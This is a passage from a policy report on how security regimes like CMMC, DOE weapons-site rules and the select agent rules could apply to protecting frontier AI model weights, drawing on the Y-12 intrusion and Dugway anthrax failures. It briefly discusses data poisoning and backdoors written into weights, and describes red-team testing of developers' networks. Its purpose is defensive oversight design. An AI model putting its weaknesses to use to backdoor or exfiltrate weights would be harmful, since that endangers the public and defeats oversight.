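But fingerprints do not help if someone poisons the training data, because the developer will record the fingerprint of a model that already has a backdoor. The developer also has to check where its data came from and who could change it during training, and the CMMC requirements help little with that. Section 1513 does at least name data poisoning.

Davies has made the related criticism that CMMC protects data but does not address keeping a production line running through an attack. The equivalent for an AI developer is its training cluster, which a saboteur could stop without reading any protected files.

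### Could it stop a foreign state?

NIST published SP 800-172 to supplement SP 800-171, which it had not written to stop the best state hackers. The supplement adds 35 requirements for that purpose, and the department chose 24 of them for Level 3. A Level 3 contractor must have a round-the-clock security operations centre, a response team that can deploy within 24 hours and a plan for supply chain risks. It must also hunt for intruders who may already be in its systems, and must have experts attack those systems at least once a year.

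Some of the 11 requirements the department left out matter a great deal for protecting model weights. One would require two people to authorise critical operations, much like DOE's two-person rule. Another would require stronger vetting of staff. A third would require contractors to rebuild systems periodically from a trusted copy, which can remove an undetected intruder. The department may have thought these too expensive for makers of aircraft parts. Cost is a weaker reason for a frontier developer to omit them, and a regulator could restore all three.

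Even then, Level 3 would fall short of what Anthropic recommends for the most dangerous models. RAND counts Level 3 among the measures for SL3, and its benchmark for SL4 adds much more. Level 3 does not limit how fast data can leave the servers, for example. RAND's experts would therefore expect Level 3 to provide less protection against "advanced persistent threats" than the certificate implies.

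CMMC's requirements are also slow to change. The department still uses Revision 2 of SP 800-171, from 2020, although its successor has been available since 2024. Slow updates are tolerable for a rule about passwords but more worrying for defences against hackers who now have capable AI models. Davies herself gave hackers' use of these models as a reason for moving to continuous checks.

### Where the boundary falls

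A CMMC Level 2 assessment covers the systems in a contractor's network that hold CUI, the systems that protect them, and the systems that could hold CUI even though the company does not intend them to. Other systems are out of scope if the contractor keeps them physically or logically separate. Many contractors save money by putting all their CUI in a small separate network, so that the 110 requirements apply to far fewer machines.

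An intrusion at Anthropic gives a way to test this approach. In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk. It said the intrusion had exposed some customer contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations.

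The table shows roughly where the boundary would fall if a rule replaced CUI with closed weights. It describes a generic developer's network, not Anthropic's.

| System | Inside the boundary? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that store or run the weights | Yes | They hold the protected asset |
| The login service for those servers | Yes | It protects the asset |
| Researchers' laptops that could download weights but are not supposed to | Yes, with lighter checks | They could hold the asset |
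| Payroll, sales and messaging systems | No, if separate | They neither hold nor protect it |
| A supplier's software connected only to those business systems | No, if separate | The same |

The route Cathedral described would probably lie entirely outside the boundary. A developer could have scored 110 and lost its salary records the same day without breaking any of the rules. This might even be a success for the boundary, since its purpose is to protect the weights. If Anthropic's account is right, the intruders got into the business systems but the weights stayed out of reach.

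Business systems that hold none of the model weights can still contain most of what a thief needs to steal them. Messages can reveal which engineers administer the weight servers, and may contain a password. Salary records could help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to bribe.

Extending all 110 requirements to the whole company would deal with this, but a developer with 600 machines inside the boundary and 8,000 outside it (invented numbers) would have to apply them to about 14 times as many machines. It would cost less to keep the boundary narrow and require the developer to assume that intruders already control everything outside it. The developer would then have to show that an intruder with full control of the business systems, including every message and ordinary staff password, still could not reach the weights, and government testers could check this by attempting the attack.

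Outside suppliers need a similar rule. An early version of the CMMC regulation would have required the companies that run contractors' IT systems to get their own certificates, but the department dropped that requirement. Summit 7 argues that the change created redundant work, because each contractor must now have the same provider's services assessed again. For AI, the obvious candidates for their own certificates are the cloud companies that store weights for several developers.

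The boundary would also change often. CMMC calls for a new assessment after a major change to the assessed network. Such changes are rare at a company that makes valves, but a frontier developer may add a data center or a new cloud provider several times during a three-year certificate. It would make more sense to assess each new site before the weights arrive there, and to have the developer's systems automatically report each new connection across the boundary.

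## Checking that the defences work: Y-12 and other failures

A security baseline is of little use unless someone checks that the defences it requires still work. In 2012 that checking failed at the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where contractors make uranium parts for nuclear weapons. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the best-guarded sites in the country. On July 28, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the building that stores its highly enriched uranium.

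### The night of the intrusion

The activists arrived in the early morning with bolt cutters. They crossed a boundary fence without sensors on a ridge, then cut through three fences with sensors around the storage building. In *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's transcript of a hearing held that September, deputy energy secretary Daniel Poneman said guards should have arrived within a minute or two of the alarms. Their actual response time is classified.

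The sensors at Y-12 worked. The activists set off many alarms, according to a federal official's letter reported by Oak Ridge Today. The guard force knew about the alarms immediately, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. The most detailed public account of the guards' response is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012).

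Guards were supposed to check an alarm by looking at the area directly or through a fixed camera. The fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for about six months. An officer inside the building instead used a camera that could turn and zoom. The rules prohibited this because an intruder can watch where such a camera is pointing and stay out of view. The camera showed the activists cutting through the fence, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the nearby gun port or window.

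The activists painted slogans on the building, splashed it with blood and beat on the wall with a hammer. Officers heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance workers, who they said often turned up at night without notice. Site officials confirmed that people worked at those hours, but said the guard contractor helped approve the work.

The first officer to arrive stayed in the patrol car to take a phone call, and noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered. The officer did not draw a weapon or secure the area, and let them take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor then arrived and took control.

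The activists never got close to the uranium, which was behind thick concrete walls with hidden gun ports (Priest, 2012, *Security lapses at nuclear complex identified two years before break-in*). Those inner defences might have stopped a real attack, but they might also have killed three unarmed people. Sharpshooters at the site told investigators they might have fired if they had had a clear view.

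### Why the alarms did not help

In May 2012, federal inspectors reviewed Y-12's alarm system and found a high probability that it would detect intruders, and they seem to have been right. But guards stop an intruder only if a sensor detects the intruder, someone judges the alarm correctly and the guards arrive in time. If the chances of these are 95%, 30% and 50% (invented figures), the chance of stopping the intruder is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 14%. Better sensors that raise the chance of detection to 99% would add less than one percentage point. Raising the chance of judging the alarm correctly to 90% would triple the chance of stopping the intruder, to about 43%.

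The department's inspector general, Gregory Friedman, told the House committee that frequent false alarms, many of them from animals, had left the guards "somewhat" numb. A new alarm system, Argus, had recently made this problem worse. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015) reports that Y-12 installed Argus as part of an upgrade costing over $50 million and connected it to old sensors and wiring to save money. Argus was more sensitive than the system it replaced, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when it came into use.

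An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If it installs software that flags more unusual behaviour on its servers but hires nobody to investigate the extra alerts, its staff may start closing them without looking.

### Six months without a camera

Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant" instead of "critical", which allowed it to put off repairs. The Pantex weapons plant rated its cameras critical. DOE required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but NNSA, which oversaw Y-12, had its own policy with no time limit. A senior contractor official first said Y-12 had to repair critical items in 5 to 10 days, then acknowledged this was only a goal.

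The repairs were easy. Podonsky, DOE's security chief, told the House committee that one of two broken cameras took 24 hours to fix. According to his inspectors, fixing the other only required flipping a circuit breaker.

Y-12 tested its equipment, but only checked that each device was sending a signal. One device had another feature, which the public report does not identify, that would probably have revealed the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone. That feature was not working, and nobody knew for how long.

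While equipment was broken, Y-12 relied on compensatory measures, such as sending a guard to look whenever an alarm went off. This is reasonable for a day or two, but some of these measures became almost permanent. Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of failed equipment, yet nobody worked out whether the failures together left part of the site exposed. Guards starting a shift often did not learn that a camera was broken until they tried to use it.

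The contracts made coordination harder. B&W ran the site and its cameras and alarms, while WSI-Oak Ridge provided the guards under a separate contract. By October 2011, future users of Argus had listed almost 200 problems with it, 36 of them critical to its functioning. The project finished on schedule and within budget, but the project manager had put off dealing with these problems until after the changeover, and security officials had been told not to raise them at daily project meetings.

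Similar gaps could arise at an AI developer that rents its data centers. If a cloud company maintains the cameras and access logs while the developer's staff respond to alerts, those staff need to know each day which equipment has failed.

### What the overseers knew

Federal officials at Y-12 sent headquarters favourable quarterly reports based on the contractors' self-assessments. NNSA then used those reports to give the contractors high ratings. Some officials said to the inspector general that they could not make the contractor repair anything as long as it had identified the problem and put a compensatory measure in place. One said they had been told not to evaluate how contractors did their work.

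This approach, known as "hands-off, eyes-on" oversight, was part of reforms that began in 2009. The reforms responded to contractors' complaints about duplicate inspections and to growth in NNSA's physical security budget, which had doubled between 2001 and 2008 to $728 million. GAO reported in 2014 that some officials thought the new approach helped them concentrate on riskier activities. However, Y-12's system for monitoring its own performance, which NNSA had certified, did not track false alarm rates or the maintenance of security equipment until after the intrusion.

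Inspectors had found many of the problems years earlier. A full inspection in 2008 found serious weaknesses, which the site corrected in 2009, but Podonsky believed the improvements had decayed by 2011. His office scaled back its full inspections from 2010 until April 2012 and did not do another at Y-12 until after the intrusion. Its more limited work still produced warnings, including classified reports from 2010 that, according to Priest, described broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards. NNSA's head, Thomas D'Agostino, told the committee that he usually read the summaries of such reports and now thought he had to read every page.

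Officials also missed a chance in March 2012, when federal staff watched the contractor inspect its own motion sensors at Y-12. The staff concluded that the test was too weak and that the contractor had wrongly exempted itself from a stricter one. Other federal officials at the site decided that this was not a vulnerability.

DOE's threat policy required Y-12 to prepare for well-armed terrorists with inside help. The site had not fully complied with the 2008 version, and in December 2011 NNSA told it to stop trying, because officials expected a less demanding version soon. But full compliance on paper would have made little difference on July 28. A working camera and a guard who looked out of the window would probably have been enough to stop three people with bolt cutters before they reached the building. A demanding threat policy helps a site decide which defences to build, but someone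 still has to keep them working. Similarly, an AI developer could design its defences against 100 state hackers and still lose its model weights to an amateur with a former employee's password.

### What changed, and what did not

Y-12 suspended nuclear operations for about two weeks. It repaired the cameras and reclassified them as critical, retrained its staff and added patrols. The guard contractor dropped a plan to cut 70 jobs, and NNSA put the guards under the company that ran the rest of the site. The two most senior contractor officials there retired within 12 days.

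A month after the intrusion, Podonsky's office sent inspectors to test the guards. On the night of August 29, one of them found a copy of the next day's written test in a patrol car. The Department of Energy Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12 National* (2012) confirmed that captains, lieutenants and officers had received the questions and answers in advance. Guard company staff said they had mistaken the test for a training aid and had not meant to cheat, but the investigators found this hard to believe.

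The inspectors had sent the test to a B&W manager to check its accuracy, because federal officials at such sites often knew too little about guard work to review it themselves. A regulator without its own experts in AI security would have to ask developers for the same kind of help.

The longer-term reforms went badly. NNSA began regular security inspections of its own in 2013 but soon stopped them. It also reorganised its headquarters security office twice and ended up with roughly the original structure. ExchangeMonitor obtained a redacted report of the inspection that followed the intrusion. According to its *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), headquarters had recommended cutting alarm technicians when the site was asking for more.

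From May 2012 to July 2014, false and nuisance alarms still made up, on average, more than 35% of the alarms Y-12's operators handled each month. A review for the site estimated that fully fixing the system would cost another $300 million, although NNSA said the true cost was unknown. A separate federal review found that the risks behind the intrusion were concentrated at Y-12 and not widespread at similar sites.

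### Dugway: a test that missed live anthrax

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, produced anthrax spores for research. It irradiated them to kill them, so that outside laboratories could use them without the controls that apply to live anthrax. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland grew bacteria from a sample that was supposed to be dead. Investigators found that over about 12 years Dugway had sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories in the United States and abroad. Of the 33 batches still in stock, 17 contained live spores. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

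Dugway had tested its batches after irradiating them, but a Defense Department review found both the treatment and the testing inadequate. The testers examined only a small part of each batch, so they could miss surviving spores. If 20 live spores survive in a batch and the test covers 5% of the liquid, each spore has a 95% chance of being outside the sample, and the chance that the test misses all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Spores damaged by radiation may also recover after the test.

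Anyone who checked the camera at Y-12 could have seen that it was broken, whereas an inspector checking the records at Dugway would have found completed tests with clean results. The laboratories that received Dugway's spores had little reason to check for themselves, because they thought the spores were dead.

AI developers also try to make dangerous things safe before releasing them. A developer might erase drives that held model weights before returning them to a supplier, or try to remove a model's knowledge of biological weapons before publishing its weights. An overseer should check that the developer's tests would detect a failed erasure or removal. For drives, the overseer could secretly add a few that still contain data to an erased batch and see whether the developer finds them.

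### The chemical program's backlog

By July 2012, five years after the chemical facility rules took effect, the Department of Homeland Security had not approved any site's security plan. In early 2013 about 3,120 plans were still awaiting approval, and officials expected to approve 30 to 40 a month. GAO estimated that the work would take seven to nine years at that rate.

The department changed its procedures and did much better than that. By 2015, about 900 plans still awaited approval, which GAO thought would take another 9 to 12 months. But GAO also found that nearly half of the 69 sites inspected for compliance were not fully following their approved plans, which the department had spent years reviewing.

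There are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator is unlikely to face thousands of plans, but it may have to review the same ones repeatedly as developers make changes. If ten developers each made six major changes a year, and a team needed three weeks to review each change, the reviews would take 180 weeks of work a year, enough to occupy about four teams. The regulator should therefore start inspecting and testing basic defences before it finishes reviewing a plan.

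### Which checks would have caught these failures?

The table compares ways of checking by what each one did find, or probably would have found, in the three cases.

| Method | Broken cameras and unready guards at Y-12 | Live anthrax at Dugway | Chemical sites not following their plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | No; the contractors gave favourable reports | No; the tests looked clean | Unlikely, since a site would have to report itself |
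| Document review | The cameras, if reviewers had read the daily list of failures; not the guards | Possibly, if an expert had questioned the sample size | No; the plans themselves were acceptable |
| Scheduled inspection | Yes in 2008, but the problems came back | Only if inspectors had retested the spores | Yes; this is how they came to light |
| Surprise inspection | Yes | Only if inspectors had retested the spores | Yes |
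| Third-party assessment | Probably, if the assessor had tested the equipment | Yes, if the assessor had tried to grow the spores | Probably |
| Government attack testing | Yes; a tester could have cut the same fence | Only an equivalent, such as slipping in a live sample | Only where the missing measure would have stopped the tester |

Self-assessment is the least reliable check, as it was in the 2019 audit of defense contractors and at Lawrence Livermore in 2008. The laboratory gave its own physical security a passing mark, and the federal managers on site agreed. But when DOE's independent inspectors tested the laboratory, they gave its guard force the lowest possible rating.

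Surprise inspections matter most for anything an operator can improve temporarily. Y-12 could have repaired its cameras and coached its guards in the week before a scheduled inspection. D'Agostino acknowledged at the hearing that checks needed to test real conditions, not a contractor that knew what was coming. Surprise would have added little at Dugway, where the testing method was weak whether or not an inspection was expected.

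Third-party assessors can provide expertise that the government lacks, but an assessor that depends on the developer for its fee has a reason to be less thorough. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the assessor and billing the developer.

Government attack testing is the only method in the table that tests sensors, staff and procedures together against someone trying to get past them. At an AI developer, government hackers could try to copy a decoy file as large as the real weights. They might disrupt a training run by accident, so a few people there would have to know about the test. The leak at Y-12 is a good reason to keep that group very small and to exclude anyone whose work is under test.

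Attack tests are expensive, and a few good results prove less than they seem to. A developer that detects ten out of ten test intruders could still be missing up to 26% of such intruders (at 95% confidence). If it detects 30 out of 30, the upper limit is about 10%. Both figures apply only to the kind of attack tested.

Employees often know about failures before any inspector does. The people who would use Argus had documented its problems before Y-12 switched it on. Mitch and colleagues sketch a government-enforced AI regime that includes protected whistleblower reporting, alongside inspections and quarterly risk reports. Whistleblower reporting would have been an easy way to find out about the cameras, as long as someone outside the site had read the reports.

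### Measures for an AI developer's overseer

Between inspections, an overseer could track a few measurements. These should show whether the defences work, which can't be judged by counting security activities. For example, Livermore's contractor sent NNSA weekly figures on 17 measures, including the number of self-inspections it had completed, but a site can complete all its inspections and still have a broken camera. The thresholds below are invented.

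| Measure | How to count it | When the overseer should step in |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repair a failed sensor | Hours since each camera, door alarm or logging tool failed, including those still broken | A critical sensor has been out for more than 24 hours |
| Age of temporary workarounds | Days since the developer began using each one | Any is older than 30 days |
| Share of alerts investigated | Serious alerts that a person examined within 15 minutes and explained in writing | Below 95% |
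| False alarms | Share of alerts with a harmless cause, counted separately for each sensor | One sensor produces more than half of them |
| Planted alerts caught | Realistic fake alerts that staff correctly treat as suspicious | Below 90% |
| Time to detect and remove a test intruder | Hours from first access until the intruder is locked out | Any test takes longer than copying the weights would |
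| Repeat findings | Problems that the developer fixed and a later inspection found again | Any on the servers that hold the weights |

An average repair time that counts only completed repairs can hide the worst failures. Suppose a developer repairs nine cameras in a day each, while a tenth has been broken for 180 days. The average is one day, because the tenth camera is left out. The overseer therefore needs to know how long each unrepaired failure has lasted.

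Developers could improve some of these numbers without improving security. An employee can close an alert in seconds without looking into it, much as the officer at Y-12 silenced the alarm. A developer can also cut false alarms by switching sensors off. Some NNSA sites deactivated motion sensors that the rules no longer required, which may have reduced false alarms but left fewer sensors to detect an intruder. Planted alerts help with both problems, because a developer that ignores alerts or has too few sensors will miss them.

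The overseer should compare the time taken to remove a test intruder with the time needed for a theft. In the earlier example of a limited connection, copying the weights took about 89 hours. If testers start copying as soon as they get in and the developer locks them out after 40 hours, they leave with about 45% of the file. Even if the average is 40 hours, one test in ten could last 100 hours, long enough to copy everything, so the overseer should look at the slowest result as well as the average.

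The developer's systems should send most of this data to the overseer automatically, so that nobody can leave out data from a bad week. The overseer also needs enough staff to read it. At Y-12, the camera stayed broken for six months even though officials received a list of broken equipment every day.

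## Dividing duties, costs and penalties between the company and the state

An overseer that finds a broken camera needs to know who must repair it, who pays, and what happens if it isn't repaired. Under the six regimes, the answers depend largely on who owns the protected asset.

| Duty | Industrial security | Chemical rules (until 2023) | Select agent rules | CMMC | DOE weapons sites | Contractors' SCIFs |
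|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines the threat | Government, in general terms | CISA, to score sites; each site then described its own attackers | Operator, for its own site | Government, through its choice of controls | DOE, in a classified document | Government, by location |
| Writes the security plan | Contractor | Operator; CISA approved it | Operator; inspectors review it | Contractor | Contractor; DOE approves it | Contractor; the accrediting official approves it |
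| Vets people | Government, with reports from the contractor | Operator; government searched the terrorist watchlist | FBI; for Tier 1, the operator too | Contractor | DOE, with reports from the contractor | Government |
| Guards the site | Contractor | Operator | Operator | Contractor | Contractor's armed guards | Contractor |
| Inspects | DCSA, for most contractors | CISA | Health or agriculture inspectors | Mostly the contractor itself, for now | DOE, including an independent office | The accrediting agency |
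| Pays | Contractor, which may recover part; government pays for clearances | Operator | Operator | Contractor, which may recover part | Government | Contractor, which may recover part |
| Responds to an attack beyond the operator's means | Police; the FBI for spying | Police and the FBI | Police and the FBI | Federal investigators, usually afterwards | The FBI and other federal forces | Police; the FBI for spying |

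DOE owns the plutonium at its weapons sites, so it decides what threats the sites must be protected against and pays for the guards. Chemical companies and universities own the materials they hold and pay to protect them, while the government decides whether the protection is good enough. Contractors that handle government information fall in between, because the government writes the rules and the contractors pay upfront and recover some of the money.

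The share of its security spending that a company can recover from the government depends on how much government work it does. On contracts that reimburse its costs, a company can usually include a share of its general security spending. For example, a defense contractor that earned 80% of its revenue from such contracts and spent $10 million a year on security could recover about $8 million. An AI developer that earned 2% of its revenue this way and spent $500 million a year could recover about $10 million and would have to cover the other $490 million itself.

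Closed weights belong to the developer, so if a baseline followed the usual pattern, the developer would pay for security and the government would approve its plan. DOE seems to have kept the attacker it described small partly because it had to pay for the defences. A regulator that pays nothing has the opposite problem, because it can require a company to defend against almost any attacker. If the government and the developer shared the cost of the most expensive defences, both would have a reason to ask whether those defences were worth the money.

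Helping an operator against an attack it can't stop alone is the hardest duty to transfer to AI. At a guarded building, the guards and barriers only have to delay intruders until reinforcements arrive. For Tier 1 agents, guards or police must be able to reach the laboratory within 15 minutes of an alarm, unless its barriers would delay an intruder until they arrive. No agency can take control of a private company's network that quickly, and in the earlier example an intruder with a fast connection needed only 53 minutes to copy the weights.

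The government would have to give most of its help before an attack, through warnings, testing and advice. It could also agree with each developer on when federal specialists may enter the network and what they may look at, since it may hold millions of customers' private conversations.

### Duties by contract and duties by law

Industrial security, CMMC, SCIF standards and DOE's weapons-site policy all apply to companies through agreements with the government. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the work, but the government can also act against the company. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian".

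Officials can also weaken contract rules quickly, as when the Defense Department suspended CMMC's outside assessments without a vote in Congress. This flexibility would be useful in a field that changes as fast as AI, but a developer planning a data center three years ahead could not rely on the rules staying the same.

A statute can bind everyone who holds something dangerous, whether or not they want government money. The chemical rules had this advantage until their legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. Congress had first authorised them in 2006 for three years and then kept extending them. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend them for another two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass the extension in the Senate without a full vote.

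CISA could then no longer inspect sites, enforce the security plans it had approved or require companies to report their chemicals, even when a company acquired a dangerous quantity of chlorine for the first time. Operators also lost the program's watchlist checks on their staff. Many sites presumably kept their fences and cameras, but CISA could not order them to repair any that broke.

That left ChemLock, a voluntary program through which CISA advises chemical facilities on security. By December 2026 Congress had still not restored the compulsory rules. In *ChemLock and Tiering*, Coyle suggests building up ChemLock to replace them. Congress would authorise the program and reward companies that met its standards with protection under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits lawsuits over approved anti-terrorism products and services. CISA could adapt its disused online survey and add a fifth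 tier for sites that the compulsory program never covered.

Coyle's plan could reach companies that want help and fear lawsuits, but it would probably miss the careless ones, because CISA could not make anyone complete the survey. Outsiders would already bear most of the harm from a theft at an AI developer, and limiting lawsuits would shift more of it onto them, so a developer should have to show strong security in return for liability protection.

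Congress can make a lapse less likely by leaving out an expiry date of this kind, as in the law behind the select agent rules. If it wanted to review an AI security law every few years, it could keep existing duties in force until it voted to end them. One senator's objection could then delay improvements without ending the existing rules.

### What breaking the rules can cost

The penalties differ as much as the duties do. The fines in the table are the original legal maximums, which agencies have since raised for inflation.

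| Regime | What the operator can lose | Fines and criminal charges |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial security | Its facility clearance, and with it classified work | Prison for people who deliberately mishandle secrets |
| Chemical rules (until 2023) | Permission to operate the site | Up to $25,000 a day |
| Select agent rules | Its registration | Up to $500,000 per violation for an organisation and $250,000 for a person; up to five years in prison for knowingly holding an agent without registration |
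| CMMC | Eligibility for contracts | Damages and penalties for false claims |
| DOE weapons sites | Part of its fee, or the contract | Fines for breaking the rules on classified information; prison for people who deliberately mishandle secrets |
| SCIF standards | Accreditation of the room | Prison for people who deliberately mishandle secrets |

The False Claims Act lets the government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defense contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of 110 on the cybersecurity requirements that CMMC Level 2 now uses. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after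 receiving a government subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000.

Whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act work well against false paperwork, because employees who know the truth have a financial reason to reveal it. But the Act protects government money, and a developer that lied about the security of weights it had never sold to the government would probably not be making a false claim for payment. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is still a crime, but that law doesn't reward employees for exposing the lie, and an AI security law could.

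Fines have to be large enough to make complying less expensive than breaking the rules. In the earlier example, a $50 million security measure was worth only $10 million to the company, which would save a net $40 million by leaving it out. If inspectors caught half of such omissions, the fine would have to exceed $80 million to make them unprofitable. The chemical rules' original maximum fine of $25,000 a day comes to about $9 million a year, which a frontier developer could treat as a running cost.

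Revoking permission to operate is a much bigger threat, but it does not secure the asset. A biological laboratory that loses its registration can destroy its pathogens or transfer them to a registered laboratory. A developer ordered to stop work would still have the weights, possibly with fewer staff to guard them. Ordering the developer to take the weights off every connected server until it fixes the problem would protect them better.

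Regulators can also publish the names of operators that break the rules. This costs little and worries companies that could lose customers, but announcing that the servers storing a developer's model weights lack a working alarm would also help thieves. The regulator should wait to publish until the developer has fixed the fault.

### RAND's comparison of compliance regimes

The 2025 RAND study by Mitch and colleagues is the broadest attempt to draw lessons for AI security from rules like these. They say they examined seven regimes, though their list has eight:

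- the chemical rules
- civilian nuclear power
- industrial security
- the Defense Department's cybersecurity clause for contractors
- FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal agencies
- HIPAA, which protects health records
- the standards for the electric grid
- the payment card industry's own standard.

They also held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Relatively few of the interviewees worked for AI developers at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk during the change of administration.

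Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs four elements: an institution with enough authority and staff, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Their cases show what happens when one is weak. Before Congress made the electricity industry's standards enforceable in 2005, they were voluntary and some companies did not fully follow them. The number of staff investigating health privacy breaches fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose. In the payment card industry, some approved scanning tools missed known flaws, so merchants with serious weaknesses received certificates.

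FedRAMP approved cloud companies so slowly that some agencies used unapproved services. If an AI regulator took six months to approve each new server hall, developers would probably look for similar ways to bypass approval.

Mitch and colleagues then set out four approaches for AI and judged each one's likely effects.

| Approach | Which developers it would cover | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
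|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | Every high-risk developer, under a new law | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Those that want to sell to agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification that industry runs | Those that agree to join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | None by force; each chooses what help to accept | Low | Low | Low |

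They argue that the best scheme depends on how policymakers see the risk from AI. Strict government standards may be justified if policymakers think AI could cause a catastrophe, while a milder view of the risk favours lighter schemes.

These ratings are informed judgments because little public data exists on operators' security. The high rating for government standards also depends on Congress passing a law, keeping it in force and paying for enough inspectors. Congress let the chemical rules lapse, and funding enough inspectors for the health privacy rules has been difficult. A well-staffed federal purchasing scheme might protect model weights better than a compulsory regime with too few inspectors, at least for the developers that joined it.

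The study also leaves out the select agent rules, which are the closest match to the insider problem at AI developers. Its two compulsory regimes against catastrophic attacks are the chemical rules, which have lapsed, and civilian nuclear power, whose operators don't have to plan for attacks by enemy states.

### What the government does for developers now

As of December 2026, most of the federal government's work with AI developers concerns what their models can do. The main testing body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. By then, CAISI had completed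 more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models with reduced safeguards so testers could look for dangerous abilities.

These tests could help a regulator sort models into tiers, but they do not show whether anyone could steal the weights. CAISI is also a fragile institution to rely on, since SecureWorld reports that it has no permanent legal standing and that one director lost the job after four days.

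The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, added a second voluntary arrangement. It directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and directed the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A model good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify on those terms.

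The order mentions security mainly in connection with government access, which must come with protections against hackers, insiders and leaks of intellectual property. These are needed because each agency with access to an unreleased model would be another target for thieves. The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

The order also creates a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Developers would benefit because their servers run much of the same software. But the order creates no channel for warning a developer that a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit one of its engineers. The developer would have to get such warnings through other arrangements, such as the Department of Homeland Security's program for critical infrastructure.

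In August the administration reviewed its finished model-evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but declined to publish it, according to Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published hacking test might help a developer train its model to pass, but small companies can't prepare for the rules without being allowed to read them.

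At the end of September, leaders of six companies, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. The accord recommends internal controls on models, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

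An outside auditor and a board committee could improve security if they were assigned to review it. But as Deutscher describes the accord, its controls mostly address the models' dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. A developer could follow all four recommendations and still keep its weights on a poorly defended server.

Developers still decide which attackers to defend against, write their own security plans, and pay for and check their own defences. The Defense Department's contracts may change some of this for the models it buys, once it finishes the framework that Section 1513 requires.

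### Security duties in the bills before Congress

In June 2026, House members circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers would have to publish frameworks explaining, among other things, how they secure nonpublic model weights, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violating the bill's safety requirements, according to ArcaMax. The draft would also have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit the measures that protect model weights, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The audits could be valuable if GAO got the kind of access it had at the Department of Energy.

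Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The bill text (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) defines a "critical safety incident" to include accessing, changing or removing a frontier model's weights without authorisation. The definition would therefore cover an intruder writing a backdoor into the weights as well as stealing them. It might not cover poisoned training data, because the developer itself would have unknowingly made the change to the weights.

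Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the incident reports and license private verifiers to check developers. This official would have 180 days to write rules on what developers' frameworks must contain, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Those rules would be the natural place to specify the kind of attacker that developers must withstand.

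The penalties would be much heavier than under the chemical rules. PolicyRisk gives maximums of $1 million per violation per day for most breaches and $10 million for disobeying an emergency order, with up to ten years in prison if the disobedience is wilful. If the rules required the $50 million measure from the earlier example, and inspectors caught half of the developers that skipped it, the expected fines for a violation lasting more than 80 days would exceed the expected saving.

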